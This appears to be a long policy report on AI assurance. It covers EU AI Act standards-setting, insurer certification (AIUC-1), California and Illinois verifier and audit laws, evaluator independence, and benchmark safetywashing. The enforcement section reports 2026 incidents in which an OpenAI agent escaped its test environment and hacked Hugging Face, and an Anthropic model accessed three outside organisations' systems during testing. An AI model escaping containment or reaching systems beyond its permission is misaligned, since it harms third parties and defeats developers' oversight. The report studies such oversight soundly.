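The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The National Law Review reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had argued for a delay because the standards were not ready.

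### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else attends. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched online and found 143 people who said they were involved. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. The sample overrepresents people who publicise their work, but the Commission did not dispute the overall picture and acknowledged that industry held the majority.

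Large technology companies were well represented. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among the 143. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch, so its employees can sit in several delegations. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and all turned out to have "the same line manager". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in the work, explained that drafting often starts from an empty page, so companies that bring their internal policies can set the terms.

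Most of this evidence is about AI developers, who want light rules that match what they already do. Testing vendors instead gain from compulsory outside checks. The Act lets most high-risk providers assess themselves, which Corporate Europe Observatory calls a win for industry lobbying, but this hardly helped companies that sell assessments.

Some testing companies take part in the standards work. DEKRA, a German inspection company, had two people among the 143, and Giskard has said it works on European AI standards. According to Lagonsin, certification bodies helped draft EN 18286, along with developers, regulators, academics and civil society. They had ample opportunity to shape the standards, but the secrecy rules make it nearly impossible for outsiders to trace a clause to a company.

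The Commission defended the committee's make-up to Corporate Europe Observatory, saying that industry's weight was "a functional feature" of highly technical standards and that civil society had more experts there than on standards for other safety laws. It also called transparency a key principle of standard-setting (*Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, 2025), which is hard to reconcile with the committee's secret membership. Corporate Europe Observatory later complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry (*How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

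Karen Yeung and her co-author, Shaw, propose taking the most disputed subjects away from such committees and having the Commission oversee "common specifications" instead, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. This would make someone publicly answerable for the result, though the Commission would still need to find expertise.

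Some gaps in the standards have causes other than lobbying. The Act allows providers to use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, if strictly necessary. James Davenport, who leads one of JTC 21's working groups, explained that the committee had not standardised that clause because it is a permission, not a requirement, there was little earlier work to build on, and the committee lacked the specific knowledge (Davenport, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*).

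### Dobbe's objection to product standards

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) that even an independent, expert committee could not make product standards sufficient for safety. He builds on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who operate it, their instructions and their organisation, whereas reliability can belong to a single component, such as a model.

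Like Khlaaf, Dobbe argues that a reliable system can still be unsafe. An accurate facial recognition system, for example, can help a malicious user persecute people. He adds that high reliability is not necessary for safety. An aviation weather model can be wrong without causing an accident, because pilots have live measurements and training for sudden changes. Nobody can therefore establish that a model is safe without knowing how people will use it, and Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He accepts that product standards can be part of the response, but writes that they "will never be sufficient" for managing AI safety because they concentrate on technical measures.

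The argument applies well to the bank's lending software. A test might show that the software's scores are accurate on past data, but not whether staff overrule it when they should or whether a rejected customer can appeal. The argument applies less well to the chemical weapon, for the same reason that the FCA's focus on context applies less well there. A model that cannot give useful help with making one would not be safe in general, as Dobbe says, but it would not pose that severe danger in any setting.

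He also overstates how technical the standards are. EN 18286 covers human oversight and management, and other critics complain that standards are too procedural. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to specify processes more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Shrishak warned that a company could complete every step for detecting and correcting bias and still leave the harm in place. The stronger criticism may be that a standard can prescribe technical and managerial steps without anyone checking what happens to loan applicants.

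The argument for standards is that they are more specific than the alternatives. The Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", and without a standard each company would decide for itself what that means. BSI's David Cuckow said EN 18286 gives organisations a clear, practical way to demonstrate compliance, and the records it requires would help a regulator find out what went wrong. BSI sells the standard, but a clear method would still help a small company that cannot afford to have lawyers interpret every clause. Dobbe himself credits safety management with making aircraft and medical devices trustworthy, and product standards have been part of that history.

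### General-purpose models

Dobbe suggested that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI might supply some of what product standards lack. The code belongs to a separate chapter of the AI Act that covers models instead of finished products. The chapter's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations.

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
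|---|---|---|
| Example | Software that scores the bank's loan applicants | A frontier model that the bank rents |
| Main duties | Risk management, data quality, accuracy, human oversight | Evaluation, including simulated attacks; reducing systemic risks; reporting serious incidents; cybersecurity |
| Source of detail | Harmonised standards | Code of practice, until there are standards |
| Usual assessor | The provider itself | The developer, with outside evaluators under the code |
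| Enforcement | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Since 2 August 2026 |

The Act thus covers product QA and frontier risk in separate chapters, with different tests. The division is imperfect because the Act's definition of systemic risk also includes large-scale effects on fundamental rights and society. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, is narrower. Every developer who signs its safety chapter must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

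The code is voluntary, though a developer who does not sign must show compliance in some other way. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if an early and genuine search finds no qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

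This creates demand for frontier testing that customers such as the bank do not create. The second exception could weaken that demand if qualified evaluators stay scarce.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that they also covered "external evaluation" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under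 human direction’*), so the Commission is asking about the outside tests that the code calls for.

Incidents in the summer of 2026 soon tested these powers. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during testing. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient.

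No formal investigation had opened by 6 December. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings that month or in January, while a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which has a three-year term, would still have been valid that summer, provided the company passed its yearly audits. The incident does not prove that the auditor made a mistake, because a company can have a documented process for managing risk and still lose control of a test.

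The Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubted that the law covers them, because both happened in testing. If the experts are right, the Act's rules on loss of control would not apply to a model that escapes before its developer releases it.

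## Frontier evaluators, insurers and private oversight bodies

The EU's code of practice creates demand for frontier testing by asking developers to bring in outside evaluators. Some people worried about frontier risk have also tried to create demand by starting or financing companies, in the hope that ordinary business customers will pay for safety work. Others have tried to do so by asking legislators to license private verifiers, and some have kept their own evaluations out of the market as far as they could.

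### The commercial case for safety work

Juniper Ventures, an investment firm that backs AI safety start-ups, forecast in its 2024 AI Assurance Technology market report that the market would grow from about $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, more than doubling every year on average. The Social Market Foundation later quoted the 2030 figure.

The argument for commercial assurance is that businesses will not use AI they cannot trust, so they will pay for tools and experts to check it. Some of those tools and experts could then help address severe risks, and sales might support far more people than donations do. This assumes that spending on assurance will grow quickly and that some of it will carry over to frontier risk. The forecast supports only the first assumption. Its market category covers much more than alignment, so sales could grow as predicted with hardly any of the money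 going to severe risks. An investor in the sector also has an interest in forecasting a large market.

Sceptics within the safety field object that a company ends up building what its customers buy. Advai, for example, moved from government frontier work to banks and insurers. Gray Swan's agent-hijacking competition is more encouraging, but its research partners were AI developers and government institutes, which already had reasons to care about severe risks.

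### An insurer's reason to test

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) tries more directly to make safety profitable. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic, and his co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, was previously chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reported that AIUC's policies cover losses of up to $50 million.

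AIUC wrote a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, to go with the insurance. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, explains how certification works. An outside auditor accredited by AIUC examines the vendor's controls. AIUC runs technical tests on the agent, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. It repeats the tests every quarter. The first accredited auditor was Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic's management system.

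An insurer has a reason to test that an ordinary certifier lacks, because the insurer pays when a certified product fails. But this reason weakens as the possible harm grows. Suppose the bank replaces its savings chatbot with an agent that can issue refunds, and each year there is a 1 in 20 chance of a fault that costs $1 million. The expected loss is $50,000 a year. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that somebody uses the agent in an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The expected harm to society from the attack is $100,000 a year, twice the expected loss from the refund fault. But an insurer with a $50 million limit would expect to lose only $500 a year on the attack, even if the policy covered it, so it would have a hundred times as much financial reason to prevent the refund fault as to prevent the attack.

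In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser raised a different problem: AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that they make possible. He compared this with credit rating agencies, whose clients paid for inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The vendor also chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business discourages leniency, since AIUC itself would bear losses on certified agents. That is a fair answer for faults that produce claims within the policy limit, but much weaker for catastrophes.

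### Two requirements out of 51

The version of AIUC-1 released on 15 July 2026 has 51 active requirements in six groups.

| Group | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Leaks of personal data, trade secrets and passwords |
| Security | 10 | Hostile prompts, access controls, unauthorised actions |
| Safety | 12 | Offensive or biased content, angry replies, answers outside the agent's scope |
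| Reliability | 4 | Hallucinations, unsafe use of software tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Plans for failures, activity logs, checks on suppliers |
| Society | 2 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

Only the last two requirements, about 4% of the total, directly concern frontier risk, and AIUC does not put them under "Safety". It uses that heading for harmful and off-topic answers and the testing and monitoring meant to catch them. Its examples of off-topic answers are political discussion and healthcare advice, which a bank would want its chatbot to avoid. Unlike Giskard or Intertek, AIUC separates factual accuracy from safety.

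The standard is also less demanding about severe misuse than about ordinary faults. Five requirements call for outside experts to test the agent at least every three months for harmful answers, off-topic answers, customer-defined risks, hallucinations and misuse of tools. The two requirements on severe misuse don't call for an outside test, though a customer could add weapons to its own list of risks. The vendor must "implement or document" guardrails, which, read literally, would let it pass by describing guardrails that its model supplier has built. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the "Safety" and "Society" groups, because documents alone can satisfy some of their requirements.

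LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* (2026) lists 49 requirements in an earlier version of the standard. By July, AIUC had added two more, on leaked passwords and on security flaws in code that an agent writes. LatticeFlow's January list requires the guardrails against severe misuse to be "implemented and documented", which is stricter. But LatticeFlow reworded every requirement, so the difference may come from its editing.

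Counting only two requirements may understate how much the audit addresses frontier risk. Several others limit what an agent can see and do, and one requires outside testers to check whether the agent takes unauthorised actions. Those tests are somewhat relevant to loss of control, though AIUC-1 does not use that term. Customers who pay for the audit therefore get some relevant testing of agents but very little on weapons.

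AIUC has also tried to influence official guidance. The FSB published draft advice on AI in finance in June 2026, and AIUC proposed three additions the following month. One called for skilled people independent of the developers to review the performance tests and controls for high-risk uses of AI. AIUC disclosed its commercial interest and said a bank's own staff could do the review. It agreed with the draft's list of risks and said no major category was missing. This is reasonable advice for banks, but it gives regulators no new reason to ask about weapons. AIUC's proposed wording is public, so readers will be able to check whether the FSB's final text uses any of it.

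### California's private verifiers

SB 813, a California bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, originally offered AI developers protection from lawsuits if a private body certified their product. In that version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the state's attorney general would approve one or more "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", each with its own plan for checking AI models and applications. A developer could then apply to one of them for a certificate. The attorney general could reject a plan or later revoke an approval, but could not rewrite the plan.

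This version required every plan to explain how the organisation would reduce specific frontier risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; "malign persuasion"; and models that act autonomously or copy themselves out of their developer's control. The organisations could hire testing vendors to do the technical work.

The reward for certification shrank as the bill moved through the legislature.

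| Version | Who would approve verifiers | What a developer would gain in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | A defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | A presumption that it took reasonable care, which contrary evidence could overturn |
| July 2026 | A new state commission | An audit counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case |
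| Signed September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | The same as in July 2026 |

Suppose somebody used a certified model to make a chemical weapon, and the victims sued the developer for negligence. Under the first version, they would almost certainly have lost, because carelessness is not intentional misconduct. Under the second version, they would have needed evidence that the developer had been careless. Under the law as signed, the developer can show the court its audit, and the court decides how much weight to give it.

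The Senate committee's analysis sharply criticized the original offer, arguing that a certified developer would have little financial reason to keep looking for new dangers and that companies using the product would have a reason not to look at all. It also predicted a "race to the bottom" if certifiers competed for clients by lowering their standards. Under the bill, each certifier was to audit its own independence.

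Fathom, the bill's sponsor, sharpened the dispute over capture when it told the committee that probably only a handful of bodies had the expertise to qualify, and that it was one of them. A coalition of consumer and children's groups doubted that anybody except Fathom could meet the requirements. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, complained instead that the bill gave industry too small a role in the new organisations. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because private experts could update standards faster than a government agency.

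Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker bill on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for choosing "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one. A verifier may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

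The signed law no longer contains the list of severe risks. A verifier must show that it can assess "the risks posed by an AI system or model", but the law does not specify which risks, although the new chapter's title still includes "Artificial Intelligence Safety". Depending on the agency's criteria, a specialist in biological weapons and a firm that tests banking chatbots could both qualify. The law directs the agency to hold working groups that include "AI safety experts" and engineers from competing AI companies, so both will have a chance to say what "AI safety" covers. BSA, a software trade association, objected that the bill contained few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers.

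SB 813 has not yet created any demand for work on severe risks. The original version might have, because developers would have paid a lot for near-immunity. But it would also have made a lenient certifier more valuable to them than a strict one, since the protection did not depend on how thorough the check was.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois used a mandate instead of a reward. On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It applies to large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

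The law focuses on severe harm. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes as mass casualties or major property damage from weapons assistance, autonomous attacks or a model escaping its developer's control. An independent auditor must check each year whether the developer has complied. Commercial auditors will therefore have paying clients for work on frontier risk, but only because the state requires developers to hire them.

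The auditor checks compliance rather than testing the model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), which compares the two states, the audit report must cover material departures from the law's requirements and the developer's internal controls. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every weapons test it had promised without judging whether those were the right tests. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same weakness, although the Illinois audit is at least about catastrophic risk.

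A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would go further. Released by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June 2026, it would have a federal centre license verification organisations. Large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year. The verifier would check whether the developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer had followed it. The centre could suspend a verifier's licence and refer problems to the attorney general. Verifiers would have more to fear from the regulator than under the original California bill, but developers would still choose and hire their own.

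Other states have been more cautious. Virginia has told officials to study whether such verifiers would work, according to DLA Piper (2026), and TechNet lists a bill in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement that later negotiations removed, and the NYU centre attributes the removal partly to industry pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law. A company can more easily accept an audit against its own framework than one against someone else's, though their support does not prove regulatory capture.

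### Auditing the developer

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he described it as a non-profit think tank trying to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. AVERI aims to develop the practice of auditing, so its influence depends on other organisations adopting its ideas.

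AVERI published its main proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, the same month. The paper, led by Brundage, defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs "deep, secure access to non-public information". The contributors came from more than two dozen organisations, including UL Solutions, a commercial product-testing company. According to the paper, being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim.

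The proposal differs from product testing mainly in what the auditor examines. A tester of the bank's chatbot examines only that product, while Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to also examine the AI systems that developers use internally, the developers' information security and how they make decisions about safety. An audit limited to released products would have missed the developers' own tests that went wrong in the summer of 2026.

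The paper uses four AI Assurance Levels to grade audits by how much confidence they justify. At the first level, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, verification is continuous and meant to remain reliable even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Because the levels describe the audit rather than the model, a fourth-level audit could find that a model is dangerous. This avoids the main ambiguity of a grade such as MLCommons' "Good", which readers can easily take as a statement about acceptable risk. A company could still advertise its assurance level as if it were a safety rating.

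AVERI's scope is broader than weapons and loss of control. In a January interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI* (2026), Brundage listed four kinds of risk: unintended behaviour, misuse, social harms that emerge from widespread use, and ordinary security weaknesses. He is therefore trying to distinguish frontier auditing more by the companies it covers and the depth of auditors' access than by a narrow list of harms.

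Brundage expects demand for audits to come from insurers and AI companies as well as from regulation. AVERI accepts free use of models from frontier developers but no cash. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million from funders including Fathom and AIUC. AIUC's contribution is the clearest case here of an assurance company paying for work on severe risk. But it only weakly supports the commercial argument, because AIUC was a young company with $15 million from investors, so the donation may not have come from customer revenue. Both funders would also benefit if outside audits became routine.

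### Access, payment and publication

The arrangements differ most in what the outsider can see, who pays and what the public learns.

| Arrangement | Access | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of the bank's chatbot | The finished product | The bank | Whatever the bank and the tester agree |
| AIUC-1 | The deployed agent and evidence about its controls | The agent's vendor | A certificate; buyers have to ask for details of the tests |
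| California's verifiers | Not set in the law | The assessed company may pay, whatever the result | A yearly report on the verifier's methods and funding |
| Illinois audits | All materials reasonably necessary | The developer | The developer publishes a summary; state officials can see the full report |
| Anthropic's proposal | The most capable models and an unredacted risk report | Government or pooled funding suggested | The evaluator publishes its own review |

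Anthropic published its proposal in June 2026, and the California Assembly committee quoted it at length. The proposal would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer. They would have to protect confidential information but could publish anything else, including complaints about how the developer had treated them. These terms are much better for evaluators than those of an ordinary testing contract. However, Anthropic is one of the companies the evaluators would examine, and the law does not include them.

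METR has worked under some of these conditions voluntarily. It tests how well frontier models carry out long tasks without help. Its evaluations are funded by philanthropy, not by AI companies, but it depends on those companies' cooperation, and they have given it free access to models. When it reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. It said this was not true of its other published reports. Such approval is normal for a testing firm hired by a bank, but here it meant that OpenAI could have stopped the public from reading findings about the risks of its own model.

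Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them, also depends on developers for access to models before release. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, responded to this problem by setting minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Without common conditions, a developer can choose the evaluator that asks for the least. However, the conditions bind only the evaluators that accept them, and a commercial tester that needs the contract has a reason to reject them.

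Pooled funding would remove some of that pressure, because an evaluator could refuse bad terms without losing its income. The money would probably still come from frontier developers, which have the most to contribute and the most at stake. A compulsory levy would prevent them from withdrawing their funding after a critical report, but neither the California law nor the Illinois law includes one.

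## Whether the wider meaning helps or weakens work on frontier risk

Frontier evaluators need money and allies, and they can find some by sharing the name "AI safety" with people who work on bias, privacy or faulty products. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, thinks this is a mistake. He wants one name for "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for ensuring that banks' AI makes fair loans, as Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, also asked for more precision, so that someone worried about deepfakes would talk about deepfakes. He guessed that "safety" was near its maximum coverage and that people would soon turn to other words. Within a year, MLCommons had chosen "reliability" and Britain had chosen "security".

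Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that the broad meaning came first. In her account, academic researchers and then technology companies' trust-and-safety teams defined the subject broadly, before the British institute tried to narrow it to technical problems with future models. She said American policy had kept the broad meaning, citing a speech in which the vice-president covered young people's mental health, fraud against older people and surveillance of workers.

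Each side is partly right about the history. Yudkowsky's circle was writing about machines with general intelligence in the mid-2000s, and Albergotti recalls that people who studied algorithmic bias used to consider theirs a separate field. But by 2016 the field's best-known research agenda covered accidents of every size. Nelson's example of narrowing is weak, because Rishi Sunak included bias and misinformation in the British institute's remit when he founded it. In any case, the older meaning is not necessarily more useful.

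Yudkowsky also suspected that people working on bias were broadening every term for anti-extinction work in order to end that work. He offered no evidence, and Fearnley and Habli give a simpler explanation for most of the widening, which is that chatbots can do new kinds of harm. The exchange was about bias and diversity, and nobody in it mentioned testing vendors or plain accuracy, so its arguments apply only partly to product QA.

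### What each hypothesis predicts

Dilution and the coalition effect each combine several claims, which could be true or false separately.

| Hypothesis | Claim | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Money and staff move away | Frontier work loses budget or people to product testing |
| Dilution | Expertise is spread thin | The same specialists take on unrelated subjects, and frontier tests get later or worse |
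| Dilution | The term becomes politically tainted | Politicians who dislike one meaning cut the work done under another |
| Dilution | Buyers or ministers are falsely reassured | People treat a good product score as evidence about severe risk |
| Coalition effect | More allies | Groups that care about other harms support frontier measures |
| Coalition effect | Shared tools | Methods built for products also help to find severe risks |
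| Coalition effect | Budgets survive a change of government | Broad programmes keep their money when ministers change |
| Coalition effect | A trained workforce | People who learned to test products later take frontier jobs |

The first claim depends on whether one measures frontier risk's share of funding or the amount it receives. Suppose an institute spends all of its £10 million on frontier risk, then widens its remit, receives £40 million and spends half of it on frontier risk. Spending on frontier risk has doubled to £20 million, although its share of the budget has halved. Whether frontier risk has lost money because of the change depends on how much the institute would have received with a narrow remit, which nobody can observe.

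Causation is just as hard to establish. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the opposite complaint, that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. For each supposed effect of that talk, it considers whether the effect is real, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. For example, it suggests that ChatGPT caused the rise in investment and that the boom then led to more worry about extinction. Both hypotheses here have the same problem, because the spread of AI since 2022 would probably have increased both product testing and budgets for frontier risk work, whatever either was called.

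### Safetywashing

The best measurements concern false reassurance. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how far popular safety benchmarks simply measure how capable a model is. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled each test to the same average and spread.
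2. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted mix of scores on which the models differ most. This mix accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

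A Spearman correlation is 100% when two rankings match exactly, 0% when they are unrelated and −100% when one reverses the other. With no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the gap between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared gaps add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

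| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on overseeing AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
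| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability, which leaves them open to safetywashing.

The top and bottom of the table matter most for frontier risk. Ren and colleagues describe TruthfulQA as little more than a new name for accuracy, which is also what product QA mainly tests. Larger models usually have higher TruthfulQA scores and more knowledge of biological weapons. A buyer who sees only the score, labelled "safety" in a brochure, will believe the model has become safer when one of its most severe risks has grown.

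An accuracy test can still be a safety test, as it was for the colonoscopy application in Singapore. Ren and colleagues argue that a problem likely to shrink as models improve needs less research effort than one likely to grow. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would instead judge the work by how much harm it prevents. Ren and colleagues also had some reason to prefer a narrower field, since several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which is known for its warnings about extinction.

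One account suggests three causes of safetywashing: people assume that anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is safety work, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants. It does not mention testing vendors, and two of the three causes operate within research.

### What later benchmark studies found

Ren and colleagues' models are now old, but later studies found related problems. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They dropped eight benchmarks with technical problems and compared how the rest ranked the models. Benchmarks of the same ability mostly ranked the models similarly, but benchmarks with the same safety label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often did not. For bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour, the safety rankings correlated more strongly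 with ability rankings than with each other, though the correlation with ability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

One of their examples is the accuracy score on BBQ, a bias benchmark. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, and the score correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. It is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between safety benchmarks does not necessarily mean the benchmarks are bad, because a concept such as bias may have several independent parts. Even then, a buyer cannot judge all of those parts from one score.

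Tests of AI agents have this problem too. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a test in which a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches) with precision (the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct). A program that always answers "unsafe" has perfect recall, and its precision is 52.7%, the share of records that are unsafe. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested.

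The choice of benchmark also changed which model looked safest. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark, so the exact figures are uncertain. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites another study that found almost no basis for generalising from one safety benchmark to another.

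For frontier risk, the most serious gap in safety benchmarks is that few of them measure the severity of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or wholly on pass rates. A plain pass rate counts an insult and a working weapons recipe as equal failures. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

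Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate on a type of request by how often people make that request. A model that fails to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm, when these make up 5 in every 10,000 conversations, would fail about once in 90,000 conversations. This measure is more realistic than a raw pass rate, but on its own it would give almost no weight to weapons, because hardly anyone asks about them. Yu and colleagues therefore also want the calculation to include severity, as Guide 51's definition of risk requires.

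These studies show that a general safety score can mislead, but they don't prove that one has misled decision-makers. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) warns that benchmark scores already shape procurement guidelines and checks before release, though people rarely audit what the scores measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against using benchmark results alone as assurance for policy decisions. Researchers could test the effect directly by showing officials a model's good overall score and checking whether they then ask for fewer tests of its weapons knowledge.

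### Whether one worry crowds out another

Experiments on public opinion have tested the reverse of dilution, which is whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

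Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. The main sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale after reading about extinction. This drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third experiment.

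Testing for dilution means checking whether reading about unfair loans makes people worry less about weapons or loss of control. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments included a group that read about immediate harms, and they have published their data, so somebody could check. Their results make the simple version of dilution, in which people have a fixed amount of worry to share out, less plausible. But a minister does have a fixed budget and a fixed number of officials. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that these experiments leave open questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

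### Allies and shared tools

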